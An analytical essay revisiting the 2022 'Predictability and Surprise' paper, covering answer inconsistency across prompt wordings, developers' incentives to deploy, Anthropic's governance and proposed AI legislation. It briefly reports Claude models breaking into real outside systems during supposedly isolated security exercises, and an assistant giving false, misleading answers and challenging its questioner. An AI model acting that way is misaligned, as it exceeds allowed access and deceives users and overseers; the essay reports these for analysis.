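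A developer who tests one wording can thus miss an ability that another wording would reveal, or credit a model with one that it rarely shows. For 11.3% of MMLU questions, a typical model's result on the benchmark's wording was the opposite of its result on most other wordings. Some of this is probably luck, because a model guessing among four options will sometimes be right in one of its seven to ten tries. Luck is a less likely explanation in mathematics, where a model has to produce the answer itself.

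Unplanned situations can also reveal behaviour that deliberate testing missed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents, partly because no test exercise had given mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

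### Different answers to the same question

A model's output can be hard to foresee even when the input is fixed. Ganguli and colleagues illustrate this by asking Anthropic's 52B assistant to say something offensive. It listed offensive things that other AI systems had supposedly done, and got details wrong about IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. When asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned the questioner's authority. The example shows that replies can be irrelevant and false, but one conversation isn't enough to tell how much they vary.

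Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) have since measured that in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four questions correctly on four separate attempts, for 16 correct answers in all. By this standard, the same five models passed 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

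The drop is smaller than chance alone would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. This makes the failures somewhat easier to manage, because repeated testing can identify many of those questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

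These scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong within four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-try scores, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A fair comparison of consistency would need people to answer 16 times as well.

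A model may fail the exam because it answers the same question differently on another try or because a small change in the question throws it off. Faghih and colleagues separated these causes by giving four models seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, changing the wording altered whether the answer was right more often than asking again did. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it changed. A developer who checks reliability by repeating one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable the model is for users who word their questions differently.

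Averages can hide the difference between a reliable model and an erratic one. If A is the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly, then over k randomly chosen wordings:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − A)^k

chance of success every time = A^k

Suppose one model always answers half of the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, while another has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Both average 50%. If each question is asked in five different wordings, the first model answers 50% of the questions correctly at least once, and the same 50% correctly every time. The second model answers 97% correctly at least once and 3% correctly every time.

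Real models differ less than this, but the effect is common. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages and found that the two measures ranked the models in opposite order in about half of the pairs. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points more likely than its successor, LLaMA-3.1 8B, to get all five wordings right, but 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right. A programmer who can run each attempt and discard the failures might prefer the newer model, while a business that sends every answer to a customer would do better with the older one.

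## Why developers deploy anyway, and what the authors proposed

Ganguli and colleagues did not expect uncertainty of this kind to hold companies back. They predicted that developers would build and release more large models despite the potential for harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. Scaling laws tell a developer in advance what a bigger training budget will buy, so the investment is fairly safe.
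2. Nobody can tell in advance which specific harms the bigger model will be capable of.
3. Developers have strong economic, scientific and prestige motives to build such models.
4. Developers will therefore release models before they know what the models can do.

Ganguli and colleagues write that scaling laws turn model-building from a craft into engineering, because a developer can calculate the resources a result requires and compare their cost with the value of the result. Developers have an economic motive because they can use a finished model in products such as search engines. Large models also make new kinds of AI research possible and bring prestige to companies and countries at the frontier. The paper also lists four obstacles: cost, a shortage of engineers, worries about safety, and a lack of standards for responsible release. Cost and the shortage of engineers keep most organisations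 out, but they don't make a rich company wait. Only safety worries and the lack of standards could do that, and in 2022 companies largely judged both for themselves.

Motives alone don't explain step four, because a company that is eager to build could still test for a year before releasing anything. Open-endedness is part of the explanation, because it means that developers release any model before they fully know what it can do. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a press report in which Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Predictability and Surprise* and is Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example from his time at OpenAI. While training GPT-3, the company discovered that the model could speak Italian and write Python. It learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript.

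The stronger claim, that companies will test less than they could have, depends on competition, and the evidence is mixed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. So a leading company can slow down, at least a little. But six weeks is small next to how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

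### Can a scaling curve predict profit?

The first step of the argument goes quickly from a model's loss to the money it can earn. Ganguli and colleagues tried to connect the two with a small experiment on film recommendation. They chose recommendation systems because these earn revenue, have known effects on society, and had rarely been studied with large language models. They asked Anthropic's models to predict how people would rate films, with no worked examples and almost no access to rating data.

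The error in the predicted ratings fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. The larger models beat a simple baseline, which had an error of 0.98. This took the researchers hardly any effort, and they called the result surprising. The best specialised system had an error of 0.82.

Going from the smallest model to the largest had therefore produced an improvement of 0.12, and matching the specialised system would take another 0.12. Ganguli and colleagues extrapolated their curve and estimated that this would require 800 trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as Anthropic's 52B model has. They found the figure hard to believe. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data and depends on developers continuing to improve models mainly by adding parameters, which the Chinchilla paper gave reason to doubt a month later.

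The experiment mostly shows that a return can be predictable and still be poor. An investor who trusted the curve would not pay for a giant model to recommend films. The case for investment has to be that a single model can do thousands of jobs tolerably well, and that customers will pay for enough of them. Scaling laws don't predict that revenue, and the paper contains no revenue figures. The premise is well supported if "returns" means lower loss, but much less so if it means profit.

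Investors acted on it anyway. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing includes $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. These leases are commitments to spend, so they are evidence of how strongly people believe in returns to scale. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critical essay, notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row, which is some evidence of the returns themselves.

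### Ten models in under two years

A timeline of ten models, running from GPT-3 in May 2020 to January 2022, was the evidence in 2022 that developers were already responding to these incentives. Ganguli and colleagues reproduced the timeline in the September 2022 version of their policy memo.

| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175B |
| Pan-Gu | Huawei | 200B |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204B |
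| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178B |
| FLAN | Google | 137B |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530B |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 246B |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280B |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260B |
| LaMDA | Google | 137B |

Only the two Google models are smaller than GPT-3. The developers are all private organisations, based in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain. The timeline doesn't show which motive led them to build the models. A company might have used a scaling law to calculate its expected return, or it might have seen GPT-3 work and wanted a similar model. The number of countries that wanted their own model suggests that prestige played some part.

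Universities are missing from the list. Over the previous decade, private companies had run a growing share of the most compute-intensive experiments, and academics had fallen behind in their ability to build or even study frontier models. This leaves the search for harms mostly to the organisations with the strongest reasons to release models.

### Computing power, red teams and better tests

Ganguli and colleagues made five proposals, and the one about universities follows directly from these data. They wanted public money to pay for computing infrastructure on which academics could study large models, and universities to find ways to hire the engineers to run it. They cautioned that wider access to computation can itself add risk, since it gives more people the means to build or misuse such models.

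The idea predates the paper, since Congress had already ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time they would not otherwise have, but the amount is tiny compared with the capacity leased in Anthropic's filing. The gap between industry and academia, which the proposal was meant to reduce, has grown.

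Ganguli and colleagues also made two proposals for finding problems before users do. The first was that companies share their methods and findings from red teaming, which means deliberately searching a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. Companies already did some of this privately, and sharing would save each developer from having to start from nothing. The second was to build better evaluation tools that anybody could use. Anthropic soon acted on the first proposal, releasing 38,961 attempts by testers to make its models misbehave in August 2022.

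By 2026, though, outsiders were held back less by a lack of good tools than by a lack of access and of permission to publish what they found. For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

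METR later used extensive internal data to assess how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. That may well be true, and it could even be a good safety reason, but it means the public has to take the central evidence on trust. Competition between developers makes outside scrutiny necessary, and in this case it also limited how much of that scrutiny anyone else could check.

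The proposal to study abrupt jumps was the most academic of the five. Ganguli and colleagues asked how often jumps occur, whether they favour particular kinds of task, and whether anything measurable gives warning of them. They suggested studying jumps as systematically as other researchers had studied loss. Researchers have taken this up more fully than the paper's other questions, and methods such as hinted scaling are early candidates for a warning sign. Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists four limitations of its own safety argument, one of which is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The report also cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but that experience would be misleading if such a sudden change occurred.

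### A board that answers to the public

Finally, Ganguli and colleagues proposed experimenting with new forms of governance, inside companies and through government. They suggested that companies could have oversight bodies able to publicly criticise their decisions, or directors chosen to represent civil society. They expected governments to start with voluntary good practice and later turn some of it into standards and law.

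Anthropic's version of the first idea is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, but the general public can't, even though AI may do it very great harm. The Trust therefore holds a special class of stock that lets it choose a majority of the board, and it must use that power to balance shareholders' interests against everybody else's. The Trust did not come from the paper, since an earlier version was already in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021.

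The Trust also differs from the 2022 suggestion because civil society is represented among the trustees rather than on the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the current trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists six directors, of whom five are present or former company executives and one is a partner in an investment firm.

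The Trust's power is disputed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the stock-market filing, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic's own description confirms that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without its consent. The filing shifts the concern from investors to founders. A single share owned jointly by the seven co-founders, all of whom co-authored the 2022 paper, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If that share counts in a vote to change the Trust, outside investors could not form a supermajority without the founders.

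The founders' share also lets them elect three of the seven directors, and the Trust picks the other four. For one of those four, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of the company's employees, 凤凰网 reports. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. So the Trust can choose three directors freely, but its majority may depend on an employee vote.

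This is still much more than most companies have done to give outsiders a say. It protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who want a faster release, but it would do less to protect the public from a mistake that both the founders and the employees believed in.

### From voluntary practice to law

Government action has followed the order the paper expected, at least in its voluntary stage. On 29 September 2026 the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. In November Amodei called for binding law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and some control over the pace of frontier development. According to VandeHei and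 Allen, the plan would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His case for legislation makes the same argument about incentives as the 2022 paper, but adds a remedy. If competition pushes every company to move faster than it should, one company's restraint won't change much, and in Amodei's words "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

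The waiting period also covers a company's internal use of a model, which the 2022 paper barely considered. Ganguli and colleagues worried about releasing models to customers, but a company now takes a risk as soon as its own staff and systems start using a model. In its risk report, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models to be unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late to address the risks of internal use.

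David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford, but that they would not work for the many small customised models businesses are now making.

The charge has some force, since a leading developer gains if its rivals face costs that it can easily afford. But motive doesn't settle whether a rule is good, and Amodei presents this one as legislation for frontier models. The burden on small firms would depend on where the law draws the line between frontier models and others. That line may be hard to draw because, as the 2022 paper points out, fine-tuning can give a customised model abilities that its original developer never tested. VandeHei and Allen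 note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold high enough to spare start-ups would miss some of these models.

Other critics worry that Anthropic would ask for too little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges an earlier draft bill that leaked from the company "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Karpf asks why the head of the company that is winning the race should set the pace. That objection is stronger against self-regulation than against a statute, which would partly take the decision away from Amodei. So far Congress has passed nothing. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement.

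### What if the jumps come from the metric?

Some of the argument for regulating AI has been that dangerous abilities might appear without warning. In 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, in which they described the systems as "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Schaeffer and colleagues argued soon afterwards that abrupt jumps in ability are products of the scoring method. If they are right, this part of the case for regulation looks weaker.

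Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) concluded that people need not worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. Schaeffer said such a system might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

Developers can miss a large change in what a model can do if they track the wrong measure. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time, independently, will complete the attack about 4% of the time. If the next model gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete the attack about 54% of the time. A chart of success per step would show only the unremarkable rise from 85% to 97%.

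Regulators can still learn from Schaeffer and colleagues that pass-or-fail tests are a bad way to watch for danger. Developers should therefore also have to report partial progress, such as how many steps a model completes or how much help it needs, and should test models at intermediate sizes. Regulators could then set warning thresholds well below the level at which serious harm becomes possible. Developers would still need red teaming and monitoring after release to catch untested abilities.

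Even when a trend is gradual, people can disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data, yet its companion assessment describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations and reports that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.
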